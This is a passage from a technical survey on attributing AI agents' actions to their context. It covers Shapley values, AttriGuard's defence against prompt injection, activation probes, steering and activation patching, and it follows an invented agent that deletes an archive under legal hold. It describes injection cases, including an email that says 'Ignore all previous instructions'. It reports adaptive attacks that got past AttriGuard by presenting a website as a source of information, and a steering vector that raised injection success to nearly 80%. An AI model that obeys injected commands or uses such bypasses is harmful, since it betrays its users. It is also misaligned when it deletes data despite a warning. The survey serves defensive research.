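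The Shapley value of −1.25 is an average, and the warning doesn't have that weight in any context the agent could meet. If the warning lowered a second model's margin by 1.25 with or without the instruction, its Shapley value would also be −1.25, but only the first model discounts the warning when it has an instruction. The models differ in the interaction, which is the warning's weight with the instruction minus its weight without it. The interaction is 1.5 in the first model and zero in the second. It may be the most useful number for anybody worried about agents that ignore warnings, but neither leave-one-out nor the Shapley value shows it.

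Interactions can also hide the influence of redundant warnings. Suppose the listing and a README file both mention the legal hold, and either one alone lowers the margin from 3 to 2.5. Removing only one changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a weight of zero, although removing both would raise the margin to 3. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) demonstrates the same problem in teams where every agent has an identical clone. Removing one agent has no effect because its clone can do the same work. The Shapley value would divide the −0.5 equally between the two warnings. Researchers can also remove everything that mentions the hold together, which takes less computation, but they first need to know which passages say the same thing.

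The opposite error occurs when an effect requires two things together. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either step prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible and the scores add up to twice the real effect. Shah tested the Shapley value on an artificial case of this kind with a known answer. It assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the two steps and about zero to an irrelevant third step. The total was 0.909, close to the true value of 0.91.

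The main obstacle to using Shapley values for long histories is the amount of computation they require. Two pieces of context can be kept or removed in four combinations, and twenty pieces in more than a million, so researchers sample random orders of adding the pieces. For choosing which passages to keep in a context, *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found leave-one-out reasonable when computation is limited, but less accurate and less robust than Shapley values. With only an instruction and a suspected warning to compare, an experimenter can easily measure and report all four combinations.

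### Tracing an action through its history

Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, adapted attribution to agents in two stages. They first reveal the history to the model one component at a time, where a component is a user message, a thought, a tool output or a retrieved memory. After each one they compute the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took. A component that raises it sharply is a likely driver of the action. They then look inside the most influential components and give each sentence s a score made of two parts:

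Drop(s) = log p(action | history) − log p(action | history without s)

Hold(s) = log p(action | s alone) − log p(action | history)

Here the history runs up to and including the component that contains the sentence s. Drop is ordinary leave-one-out and measures whether s was necessary. Hold measures whether s would have been enough by itself, though a single sentence with no system prompt, task or tools is a very unnatural context for an agent.

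Qian and colleagues tested the method on eight runs of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, seven of which they designed themselves. In one, an assistant reads an email containing a hidden instruction and sends private address data to a stranger. The method identified the email as the decisive component and the sentence beginning "Ignore all previous instructions" as the decisive sentence. In another, a financial assistant told to be extremely frugal recommends a $1,000 chair. The method gave the highest score to an earlier message in which the user said that an expensive laptop had helped them earn $800. Here evidence overrode an instruction, and the attribution makes it easy to see that the evidence was about a different purchase.

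The ground truth was the set of sentences that five people all marked as most likely to have contributed to each action. The top-ranked sentence was one of these 93.75% of the time. Plain leave-one-out and ContextCite, which removes random sets of sentences and fits a linear formula to the results, both scored 81.25%. These percentages are all multiples of one sixteenth, so the difference may be only two items out of sixteen. With so few cases, the study is better evidence that the approach works at all than that adding Hold improves it.

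The method also makes ignored warnings easy to miss. It ranks components by how much they raised the probability of the action taken. If the agent deletes the archive, the legal-hold note gets a negative score and ends up at the bottom of the list. An auditor who reads only the top few sentences will correctly conclude that the agent deleted the archive because the user asked, but won't learn that there was a warning. To find out how an agent treated evidence against its action, an auditor has to look at the negative scores as well.

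### Testing whether the user or a tool output drove an action

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution as a security check while an agent runs. It defends against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. AttriGuard tests whether the agent would make the same tool call if it could still use the tool outputs as information but could not follow instructions in them, whereas most defences look for suspicious text.

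The quantity of interest is the control effect of the tool outputs on a call c:

control effect(c) = log p(c | original context) − log p(c | context with commands weakened)

Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard approximates the comparison. Whenever the agent proposes a tool call, a second language model rewrites the tool outputs. It turns code-like structures into ordinary sentences and direct commands into reports. For example, an order to send a document becomes a statement that, according to the text, someone should send it. AttriGuard then queries the agent again with the rewritten outputs, leaving the agent's earlier actions unchanged. If the agent proposes the same call, or one that a language-model judge considers equivalent for the user's task, AttriGuard allows the call. Otherwise, it blocks the call and tells the agent to continue with the user's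 task.

The test holds the earlier actions fixed because two runs that chose their own actions would soon diverge for harmless reasons. It is also the only place the rewritten outputs are used. When the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini work from them directly, it completed 61.8% of ordinary tasks, compared with 70.6% under the normal design, because the rewriting loses details that the agent needs.

On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, AttriGuard stopped every prewritten attack on all four models tested. Without a defence, the two most effective attacks each succeeded about 33% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no attacks, Gemini completed 67.4% of its tasks with AttriGuard and 57.6% without it, while Llama 3.3 70B completed 54.4% with it and 59.8% without. CaMeL, a defence that plans the agent's actions before it reads any outside material,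 also stopped every attack, but task completion fell to 38.0% on Gemini and 37.0% on Llama. AttriGuard made responses take about three times as long and, on Llama, used about twice as many tokens.

Attackers that could adapt succeeded more often. The researchers gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts at each of 61 cases. It got past AttriGuard in 6.6% of cases on Gemini and 9.8% on Llama, compared with 24.6% to 82.0% for the other defences tested this way. In every successful attack on AttriGuard, the attacker wanted the agent to visit a particular website and presented it only as a place with more information. The attacker didn't need to give a command, because an agent looking for information might well visit the site anyway.

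This result shows that instructions and evidence can be hard to separate. A false statement can steer an agent as effectively as an order, and weakening commands does not prevent that. He and colleagues also exclude cases where the user leaves the decision entirely to the agent's context, for example by asking the agent to complete every item on a to-do list that an attacker can edit. Long tasks are another weakness because every legitimate tool call has to pass the test. On travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls, Llama's completion rate fell by roughly 20%.

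AttriGuard would not protect the archive. The user asked for the deletion, so the call would survive the rewriting and go ahead. The test can catch an agent that gives tool outputs too much control, but not one that gives them too little weight. Researchers could still use its rewriting method to study warnings. If a note reads "Under legal hold. Do not delete", they could measure the margin with the original wording, with the command turned into a report, and with the note removed. The first change would show how much of the note's weight came from its commanding tone, and the second how much came from the fact it reports.

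### Causes that lie further back

Eight hand-made cases are too few to show how often attribution works. In *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,351 agent runs from AgentDojo and two other test environments. Each run ends in an action that served the user's task, an unsafe action, or a refusal on safety grounds. Language models helped label the component that was the primary cause of each outcome, and the researchers say human reviewers verified the labels.

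They tested leave-one-out and the incremental method, which reveals the history step by step as Qian and colleagues did. Overall, leave-one-out ranked the labelled cause first in 53.7% of runs, and the incremental method in 36.9%. The table uses the same measure to show the large differences within these averages.

| What the agent did | Position of the labelled cause | Incremental | Leave-one-out |
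|---|---|---|---|
| Served the user's task | Immediately before the action | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Served the user's task | Further back | 46.9 | 12.0 |
| Unsafe action | Immediately before the action | 41.3 | 85.2 |
| Unsafe action | Further back | 30.1 | 36.8 |
| Safety refusal | Immediately before the action | 18.0 | 94.6 |
| Safety refusal | Further back | 12.7 | 44.6 |

The perfect scores in the first row mean little, because those runs contain almost nothing except a system prompt and the user's request. In the other rows, leave-one-out works well when the cause is right next to the action, but much less well when other steps come between them.

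A likely reason is that agents repeat information from earlier in the context. Suppose that the agent reads the listing and writes, "The archive is under legal hold, but the user has asked for its deletion." If a researcher deletes the note from the listing, the agent's own sentence still contains the warning, so the note appears to have had no influence. Repetition would also explain why leave-one-out found the cause in only 12% of longer runs that served the user's task. The cause in these runs is typically the user's request, and the agent's earlier steps may already have made the goal obvious by the time it acts. The incremental method does better in these runs because it credits the request when it first appears, before anything has repeated it.

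Results for chains of causes fit this explanation. For some unsafe actions, Chen and colleagues also labelled the steps that spread an attacker's influence and the steps in which the agent carried out the harm. Leave-one-out's three top-ranked components included 63.5–89.7% of the steps that carried out the harm, depending on the environment, but only 21.4–29.2% of those that spread the influence.

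The natural fix is to remove the note at the point where it entered the context and have the agent regenerate every later step. This measures the note's total effect, including any effect that passed through the agent's own words. Deleting the note from a finished history measures only its direct effect on the last step. Both measurements are valid, but an investigator who wants to know whether the warning mattered at all needs the total effect, even though reruns take more compute and their results vary randomly. AttriGuard also keeps the history fixed, so it has the same limitation as deleting the note from a finished history. If an agent has already copied an attacker's instruction into its own reasoning, rewriting the tool output leaves that copy in place.

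### One action, several questions

Influence is hard to measure partly because an action may have more than one cause. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution*, give the example of an agent that cancels a flight reservation. The decision to cancel comes from the airline's policy and the customer's confirmation, but the reservation number comes from the customer's first message. They therefore have the auditor specify a question, such as which policy governed the action or where a value came from. Their benchmark, A3Bench, contains 1,396 such questions, each with one labelled source.

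The method presents the history to three small open-weight models of two to three billion parameters, not to the agent's own model. It contrasts the action taken with an alternative based on the question, such as proceeding without the value being asked about. Gradients show which parts of the history affect that contrast, and the method gives extra credit to tokens related to the question. Each small model needs two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas methods that remove pieces of the context needed about 41–64 forward passes.

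The system accepts a source if all three models agree on it. Otherwise, a fourth small model chooses among their candidates. The system found the labelled source for 64.5% of questions, compared with 60.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models that the researchers asked directly to identify the source. It took 7.4 seconds per question, compared with 14.1 for Claude, though the two ran on different hardware. Newer models would probably do better than Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the system's lead in accuracy may not last.

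The overall figure also combines very different results. For questions about which policy governed an action, the system was right 85.9% of the time and Claude 54.3%. For questions about where a value came from, the system was right only 36.5% of the time and Claude 67.7%. In 73.3% of its errors on those questions, the system chose a later mention of the value. In one run, a ZIP code first appeared in a customer's order history, and the agent then used it to update an order and later an account. When asked where the ZIP code came from, the system chose the order update. An investigation of the archive could go wrong in the same way if it traced the words "legal hold" to the agent's summary instead of finding out who put the note in the listing.

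### What counts as the right answer

Scores on these benchmarks measure agreement with labels, which are judgments about the text of a run. When five people mark the same sentence, they agree about what would plausibly have led to the action, but the model may have acted for another reason, such as a habit of following any request that contains a file path. An attribution method that correctly detected this habit would lose points for disagreeing with the labels.

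Liu and colleagues say that their traces describe the visible history and make no claim about the acting model's internal computation. On runs by Qwen3.5-9B, some smaller models matched the labels better than Qwen3.5-9B itself did, even though they were less likely to choose the same actions. This is promising for auditing with less compute, but if a method can score well without consulting the acting model, its score isn't evidence of how that model weighed its context. The labels are also open to dispute. Two reviewers gave the same verdict on 97.2% of the labels they both checked, but at least one of them flagged 17.6% of all the labels, always because another source was also plausible. Excluding the flagged labels didn't change which method ranked first.

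One reply to this objection is to plant the cause. Shah built artificial cases with known answers, although they contain no language model. Who&When Pro, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe it, comes closer to real use. It replays recorded runs of real agents and inserts a single error into each, so its 12,326 labels are based on an intervention instead of an opinion. A similar test for warnings would insert a legal hold into an ordinary clean-up task and rerun the agent many times with and without it to measure how much the hold changes the decision. The test would then check whether an attribution method gives the hold the right weight.

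## Reading the outcome of a conflict from internal activations

Attribution starts from an action that the agent has already taken or proposed, but a probe may be able to predict the action earlier. By the last position of the prompt, the model has read both the user's request and the legal-hold note. If the choice between deleting the archive and asking is more or less settled by then, a probe might predict it before anything is deleted.

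A probe can also predict correctly for uninteresting reasons. It may detect only that a note is present, or that the task is of a type in which the agent usually goes ahead. Researchers put much of their care into ruling out such reasons.

### Training a probe

To build a probe for the archive case, a researcher would run an agent on a few thousand clean-up tasks, some with warnings, then save the activations from each run and label the run. The researcher would then train the probe to predict the label from the activations and test it on runs it wasn't trained on.

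A probe's training label largely determines what it detects. "The listing contained a warning" and "the agent deleted the file" are different labels, and a probe trained on one may be poor at detecting the other. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, found this with PIShield, a probe trained to distinguish prompts containing an attacker's instruction from clean ones. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt (0.5 is guessing). On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, PIShield's AUC was 0.898 for attacks that failed but only 0.637 for attacks that succeeded, perhaps because a blatant instruction is easy both to detect and to refuse. Gupta and Tembey also cite a system called BASIS, whose probe for the presence of an attack detected it perfectly but predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of only 0.707. A separate BASIS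 probe trained on attack success reached 0.953.

The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token position. A common approach is to train one probe per layer and report the best, which slightly overstates the probe's performance unless the researcher uses separate data to choose the layer. The position affects what the result means. At the last prompt token, the model has read the whole prompt but has not started its answer, whereas a few tokens later the probe may simply be detecting the answer that the model has begun to give. If the model samples its tokens, the same prompt can lead to deletion in one run and a question in the next, although the activations at the last prompt token are the same in both. Even a perfect probe at that position can therefore predict only how likely each outcome is.

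The simplest probe is the difference of means. Let h be the activation vector at the chosen layer and position, and let μ(ask) and μ(delete) be its averages over the runs in which the agent asked and deleted. The probe's direction w runs from one average to the other, and the threshold lies halfway between them:

w = μ(ask) − μ(delete)

predict "ask" if w · h > w · (μ(ask) + μ(delete)) / 2

The product w · h is a weighted sum of the activations. A logistic probe uses the same kind of sum but turns it into a probability:

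p(ask | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training adjusts w and the constant b until the recorded outcomes are as probable as possible, usually with a penalty on large entries in w to limit overfitting. A mass-mean probe starts from the difference of means and corrects it for the way activations vary within each group:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ(ask) − μ(delete))

Here Σ is the within-group covariance matrix. Multiplying by its inverse reduces the influence of directions in which the activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons.

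Plain accuracy is misleading when one outcome dominates. If an agent deletes in 90% of runs and asks a question in the rest, a probe that always predicts deletion is 90% accurate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the probe's accuracy on each of the two outcomes, so the same probe scores 50%.

### Ruling out easier explanations

A simple check is to shuffle the labels at random and retrain the probe. Balanced accuracy should fall to about 50%. If it doesn't, the probe is overfitting or the test data have leaked into training. Shuffling can't detect a shortcut, though. If tasks with long prompts usually end in a question, prompt length predicts the real labels but not the shuffled ones, so a probe that relies on prompt length would still pass.

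To check whether a probe relies on shortcuts, a researcher can train a second classifier on surface features alone. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, did this for an agent that works from screenshots and web-page text. Their probe detected malicious banners with an AUC of 0.998. They then replaced the banner text with gibberish, keeping the banner's size, position and font. On 20 matched pairs, they could not show that the probe separated the malicious banners from the gibberish better than chance. For malicious text in pages and tool outputs, the probe's AUC was 0.705 and 0.771 respectively, while a classifier given only four numbers about each step scored 1.000. One of the four was how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, and every attack added text. A legal-hold note also adds text, so a probe for it needs to be tested against placebo notes.

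Probes can also learn shortcuts from the source of the examples. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes for malicious prompts on 18 datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when every dataset contributed to both training and testing, and 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. Eleven of the datasets contained only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe could predict their labels by recognising the dataset. A probe for warnings should likewise be tested on a kind of warning absent from its training data, such as legal holds after training on unsaved work and missing backups.

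Better training data can keep probes from relying on some shortcuts. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) examines probes that are supposed to tell whether a prompt comes from a test or from ordinary use. Standard probes relied on format, and classified ordinary requests in a benchmark's layout as tests over 94% of the time. Probes trained on paired examples, in which format and context varied independently, learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use.

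### Predicting whether the system prompt or the user wins

In *How Language Models Choose Sides*, Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026) applied several of these controls to conflicts between a system prompt and a user. They wrote 41 pairs of incompatible rules, such as answering in JSON (a format for structured data) or in plain prose, and using emoji or avoiding them. A program can check which rule a response follows. They put each rule of a pair in the system prompt in turn, and combined the pairs with 50 tasks and five wordings for each side, from a bare statement of the rule to an order to ignore all previous instructions. With the control conditions, this came to 114,800 prompts per model.

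All eight models followed the rules more than 94% of the time when there was no conflict. In a conflict, they followed the system prompt's rule between 10% and 96% of the time. A low rate doesn't show that a model disregards the system role, since it may just tend to follow whichever instruction comes last. The researchers therefore also put both rules in the user's message and computed

system authority delta = rate of following the system prompt's rule − rate of following the first rule when the user gives both

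This is a count-based version of the system role's weight. A positive value means the role helps a rule win, and a negative value means the rule does worse in the system prompt than in the user's message.

| Model | System authority delta |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.45 |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +0.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | +0.02 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −0.03 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.15 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.26 |
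| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.29 |

The near-zero value for Gemma-3-27B supports the measure, because that model's template has no system role and puts the system prompt in the user's turn. Among the three Gemma 4 models, the delta increases with model size.

The researchers chose Llama-3.1-8B for their main probing experiment because it follows the system prompt least often. They trained probes on the activations at the last prompt token, using equal numbers of prompts on which the model had followed the system prompt and prompts on which it had followed the user.

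| Classifier | Best layer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean probe | 26 | 0.97 |
| Logistic probe | 20 | 0.92 |
| Difference-of-means probe | 14 | 0.81 |
| Surface features only | none | 0.80 |
| Probe with shuffled labels | not given | 0.49–0.50 |

The surface classifier used which pair of rules was in conflict, how each rule was worded, and which rule was in the system prompt. It did well because some pairs nearly always end the same way. The best probe should therefore be compared with the surface classifier's 0.80 rather than with chance (0.50), and it still leads by 17 points. The difference-of-means probe barely beat the surface classifier.

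Even 0.80 may be too low a baseline. The surface classifier adds separate contributions from the pair of rules and from their assignment to the two roles, so it can't represent a model that prefers JSON to prose regardless of which role specifies it. Such a model follows the system prompt only when it specifies JSON, so predicting the outcome requires the combination of pair and assignment. Geng and colleagues found strong preferences of this kind. A surface classifier given these combinations would probably score higher and reduce the probe's lead.

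The best mass-mean probes reached 0.951 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.930 on gpt-oss-20b, 20 and 16 points above their surface baselines. But both scores came from activations at generated tokens, the last one for Qwen2.5-7B and the first for gpt-oss-20b. They therefore support the claim that a probe can predict the outcome in advance less strongly than the Llama result does, and the Qwen probe may largely be detecting the finished answer.

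The probes also generalised poorly. On Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained at the end of the system prompt did no better than chance at other positions, and probes trained at other positions did no better than chance there. When the researchers trained a probe on one category of rules and tested it on another, average balanced accuracy was 0.50 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.56 on gpt-oss-20b, compared with 0.68 and 0.65 within a category. A general signal that the system prompt is prevailing should carry over from language rules to formatting rules, but on these models it mostly didn't. A probe that doesn't transfer from one kind of formatting rule to another is unlikely to work on an unfamiliar kind of warning.

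### Accurate directions that do not steer

The three Llama probes detect the same outcome but point in quite different directions. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors with the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Its absolute value, averaged over layers, was 0.296 between the mass-mean and logistic probes, 0.069 between the logistic and difference-of-means probes, and 0.022 between the difference-of-means and mass-mean probes. For two random vectors with 4,096 entries, the size of this model's activations, it would be about 0.012. So the mass-mean and logistic directions are partly aligned, but much less than one might expect from their accuracies of 0.97 and 0.92.

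Balp-Straffon and colleagues then tested which directions could change the outcome. They steered Llama-3.1-8B along each one with strength α while it wrote its answer.

The experiment used four of the 41 conflicts, with 768 responses for each setting. Strong steering can break a model's output. In one setting, 98.3% of the responses were repetition loops, and the checking program still counted some of them as compliance. The researchers therefore excluded broken responses. Without steering, the model followed the system prompt in 13.2% of the remaining responses.

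The best steering direction was the average of four logistic probes from layer 12, one for each conflict. At α = 5 it raised compliance to 39.5%, compared with 11% to 26% for the individual probes. Compliance peaked at 53.0% at α = 7. The mass-mean direction separated the outcomes best on these four conflicts, but steering with it produced only 15.6% compliance and caused refusals and repetition.

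The direction that best predicts the outcome of a conflict may be poor for changing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two activation values. The first averages 2 higher when the model follows the system prompt, but varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10. The second averages only 0.5 higher, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference of means is (2, 0.5), which points mostly along the first value and, with independent normal noise, classifies about 54% of prompts correctly. The mass-mean probe divides each difference by that value's variance to get (0.02, 50), which relies almost entirely on the second value and classifies over 99% correctly. If the later layers base the output on the first value, adding the mass-mean direction has almost no effect.

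A direction's accuracy therefore depends on how cleanly it separates the recorded outcomes, while its effect in steering depends on how the later layers use it. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for errors in medical answers. Two methods found different directions that sorted the errors into three types about equally well (51.2% and 51.5%), so someone who wants to steer the model can't use accuracy to choose between such directions.

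The successful steering did not improve results in two of the eight combinations of conflict and assignment. One response counted as a success even though it followed neither instruction. The system prompt had asked for the present tense and the user for the past, but the steered model wrote in the future tense, and the program accepted this because it mainly counted past-tense verbs. The four probes came from the same four conflicts as the test, so the result doesn't show whether their average would work on a fifth. As with any steering, it also doesn't show that the model uses this direction when it isn't being steered.

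Removing part of the activations is a better test of what a model normally uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model answered "True" or "False" under instructions to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at once. Of the 100 features most aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the margin between "True" and "False" was most sensitive. Removing features that ranked high on both lists changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for features that only the probe weighted heavily and 1% for random ones. When they chose the features on half the data and tested them on the other half, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. Evidently, a probe can give most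 of its weight to features that have little effect on the answer.

### System prompts and social authority

Probes can also show whether a model handles different kinds of conflict in the same way. In *Who is In Charge?*, Zeng (2025) compared conflicts between system and user instructions with conflicts between two rules in the user's message that have different social backing. The two rules might come from a chief executive and an intern, the journal *Nature* and a personal blog, or a majority and a minority. The rules covered things such as language, length and keywords, and the model was again Llama-3.1-8B.

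For each kind of conflict, a probe at the last prompt token predicted whether the response would follow the rule with more authority, the other rule or neither. AUC was above 0.89 in every case and levelled off around layer 10 of 32. The directions for the three social conflicts were similar, while the direction for system–user conflicts was nearly perpendicular to all of them. The model also deferred to social authority far more readily than to the system prompt.

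Zeng also measured how much each rule, through the attention heads, directly raised the score of the first output token. The majority's rule contributed at least as much as the minority's in 71.0% of prompts, but the system prompt's rule contributed at least as much as the user's in only 6.5%. Together, these results suggest that the model doesn't rank every source on a single internal scale of authority. However, only the system–user conflicts split the rules across two messages, and that difference in layout could by itself change a probe's direction.

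Zeng tried to steer the model to treat the system prompt more like a majority. Zeng subtracted the average activations for system–user conflicts from those for majority–minority conflicts, then added the difference to the model's activations during new system–user conflicts. The model seemed to follow instructions more strictly, whichever role had given them. The evidence is thin because it comes mainly from one question about the capital of China with opposing word limits, and random vectors sometimes had similar effects.

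The contrast between *Nature* and a blog is the most relevant one for the archive, because a source's credibility should affect how far an agent trusts a note. Here, though, the sources were attached only to conflicting formatting rules, not to factual claims.

### Probes for tool need and tool risk

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) trained probes on agents' decisions, using activations from GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B on recorded multi-step tasks from NVIDIA's Nemotron function-calling dataset. Before each step, one probe predicted whether the task called for a tool, and another predicted whether the next tool action carried low, medium or high risk. They averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens and trained logistic probes on these raw activations and on sparse-autoencoder features. The features lose some information but let an auditor see which of them contributed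 to an alert.

The researchers then tested the probes, without retraining, on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with different tools and formats. The table gives the percentage of steps on which each probe agreed with the label.

| Probe and test data | GPT-OSS, raw | GPT-OSS, features | Gemma, raw | Gemma, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool need, Nemotron | 81.8 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 71.4 |
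| Tool need, Berkeley | 84.7 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 77.7 |
| Tool risk, Nemotron | 94.0 | 90.3 | 96.3 | 88.5 |
| Tool risk, Berkeley | 52.2 | 46.6 | 52.9 | 43.7 |

The probe for tool need transferred well. Its label describes whether a step required a tool, not whether the agent called one, so the two can be compared. In a replay of Nemotron tasks, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool on 34.2% of the steps that needed one, and the probe flagged about three quarters of these omissions. So the model's activations often reflected the need for a tool even when the model didn't call one. On the main test set, though, the probe also produced many false positives, flagging 225 of 966 steps that needed no tool.

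The tool-risk results are weaker than the Nemotron scores suggest. The GPT-OSS probe scored 90.3% on 987 actions, but 876 of those were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%. The probe did find 49 of the 69 high-risk actions, all of which would be missed by always answering "low". On the Berkeley tasks, agreement fell to between 44% and 53%. In one trading episode, the GPT-OSS probe rated all five steps as high-risk, including an account look-up labelled low-risk. The labels may explain part of the drop in agreement, since the researchers had to map the new tools onto their old risk categories by rule of thumb.

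The labels are also why we can't use this probe to answer the question about the archive. Tatsat and Shater assigned risk by keywords in tool names, so searching is low-risk, while deleting an account or sending an email is high-risk. Deleting a file therefore has the same risk whether or not the file is under legal hold. A probe could match these labels perfectly without using any of the warnings in the context. Some of the most important features for Gemma's risk probe concerned passwords and logging in, which fits a scheme that counts authentication tools as high-risk.

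Tatsat and Shater set the most important features to zero and found that the probe's predictions changed. They altered only the probe's input, not the model's own activations, so the test shows which features the probe relies on. They write that finding out whether those features affect the agent's choice of tool would require intervening while the model generates its output.

### Whom the model takes to be speaking

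The influence of a note may depend on whose words the model takes it to be, which role probes are designed to measure. Ye and colleagues found that text in the style of a user still scored 76–88% as user text under a tool tag. The scores also predicted behaviour. In 1,000 trials, an attacker's command in a web page succeeded 2% of the time when its user score was in the lowest group and 70% when it was in the highest. Ye and colleagues conclude that mistaking the speaker causes the model to comply. Mogford, a security tester who replicated the main results on gpt-oss-20b, questioned this conclusion because the score might only correlate with the real cause. Steering along the probe's direction barely changed compliance, but neither did steering along a direction built specifically to change it, so the experiment was too weak to show whether the score reflects a cause. Replacing the activations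 of the whole planted passage cut the attack's success from 75% to 25%, but random changes of the same size did as much.

One of the original researchers replied to Mogford that the probe's direction is a downstream measurement of the perceived role and was never meant for steering. The causal argument rests on a different experiment, which kept the command fixed and varied only the surrounding words that declared who was speaking. This argument is reasonable if those words affect compliance only through the perceived speaker, but they might also make the command seem more legitimate or urgent. Steering has since worked with another vector, the difference between the average activations of one command after a user declaration and after a tool declaration. Adding this vector to gpt-oss-20b's activations raised the attack's success rate from almost nothing to nearly 80%, well above the effect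 of random vectors. This makes the causal account considerably more plausible, although the vector contains everything that the declarations change, not just the perceived speaker. The result also fits the system–user experiments, where the direction that best predicted an outcome was not the one that controlled it.

### Formatting rules are not warnings

Most of the conflicts with a probed outcome are about format or style. Balp-Straffon and colleagues chose such rules because a program can check them, and they leave open whether their findings extend to safety-critical conflicts. One reason for doubt is that a model can obey a formatting rule by doing as it says, but a legal hold is a reported fact, and the model has to work out what follows from it. Another is that probes for one category of formatting rule hardly worked on another, so a model may also settle formatting and safety-critical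 conflicts in different layers or along different directions. Probes trained on a model's judgments about safety are more relevant, but applying them to actions raises other difficulties.

A direct test would use clean-up tasks with many kinds of warning and label each run by what the agent did. Some listings would contain a notice that a legal hold applies and others a notice that it has been lifted, so that the probe couldn't predict the outcome from legal vocabulary alone. The test would also keep whole families of warnings out of the training data. The most informative score would come from prompts that all contain a valid warning, because the probe would then have to distinguish prompts on which the agent will stop from those on which it will go ahead, without relying on whether a warning is present. The probe would still have to beat a classifier that uses only surface features, such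 as how firmly the user asked for the deletion.

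## Attention heads and circuits that pass on evidence and instructions

A probe that passed this test could predict whether the agent will delete the archive, but it wouldn't explain how the note about the legal hold affects that choice. Researchers use circuit analysis to look for the attention heads that carry the note's content to the position where the model begins its action, the heads that carry the user's request, and the place in the network where the model combines the two.

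The output of an attention head at the last position is

o(h) = Σ α(p) · V(h) · x(p)

The sum runs over positions p, where x(p) is the residual stream at position p, α(p) is the share of attention that position receives, and V(h) is a matrix, fixed after training, that determines what the head copies. Because of V(h), a head can attend strongly to the note without changing the action margin.

### Swapping one phrase and copying activations

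Activation patching needs two prompts that differ as little as possible. For the archive, a researcher could keep the note "under legal hold, only copy" in one prompt and replace "under legal hold" with "expired" in the other. Suppose that the action margin is −1 in the hold prompt and 3 in the expired prompt, so the model will probably ask in one case and delete in the other. (These numbers are invented.)

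The researcher runs the model on the hold prompt and saves the output of every attention head. The researcher then runs the expired prompt but replaces one head's output at the last position with the saved version. The later layers compute as usual from the altered residual stream and produce a new margin. The head's share of the difference between the prompts is

recovery(h) = (m(patched) − m(expired)) / (m(hold) − m(expired))

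If the patch lowers the margin from 3 to 2, recovery is (2 − 3) / (−1 − 3) = 0.25, so this head's output alone restores a quarter of the difference. Repeating the procedure for every head shows which heads restore the most.

The choice of replacement matters, as it does in attribution. "Expired" removes the hold but also suggests that the archive is no longer needed, so the patch measures the effect of both changes. If the replacement and the original phrase differ in length, every later token shifts, which makes it harder to match positions between the two runs, although the last positions still match.

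Copying a head's output from the hold run into the expired run tests whether that output is enough to make the model more cautious. Copying in the other direction tests whether the model needs that head to stay cautious. If two heads carry the same information, the model may stay cautious when only one of them is replaced.

A head can influence the action directly or through later components. Path patching isolates one route, from a sender s to a receiver r, by giving the patched output only to r:

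effect(s → r) = m(expired, with r receiving s's output from the hold run) − m(expired)

Researchers usually start with the components that directly affect the output, then look for the components that feed into those, working backwards towards the note.

Head ablation needs only one prompt. The researcher replaces a head's output with zeros, or with its average over many prompts, and measures

effect(h) = m(h ablated) − m(original)

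Replacing a head's output with zeros can put the model in a state that no real prompt produces, so replacing it with the head's average output usually disrupts the model less. Later components can also compensate for the missing head, because they respond to the altered residual stream. A small effect therefore doesn't show that the head was unimportant in the original run.

Direct logit attribution requires no intervention at all. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final residual stream by a vector for that token, and the resulting score is called a logit. Since the residual stream is a sum, each head adds an identifiable amount to the difference between two logits:

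DLA(h) = o(h) · (u(delete) − u(ask))

Here u(delete) and u(ask) are the vectors for the first token of each action, and the formula omits a final normalisation step. A single run gives this number for every head, but a head that passes information from the note to a later head may score close to zero. *The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses direct logit attribution to select heads for study and relies on interventions for its causal claims.

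### Heads that favour context over memory

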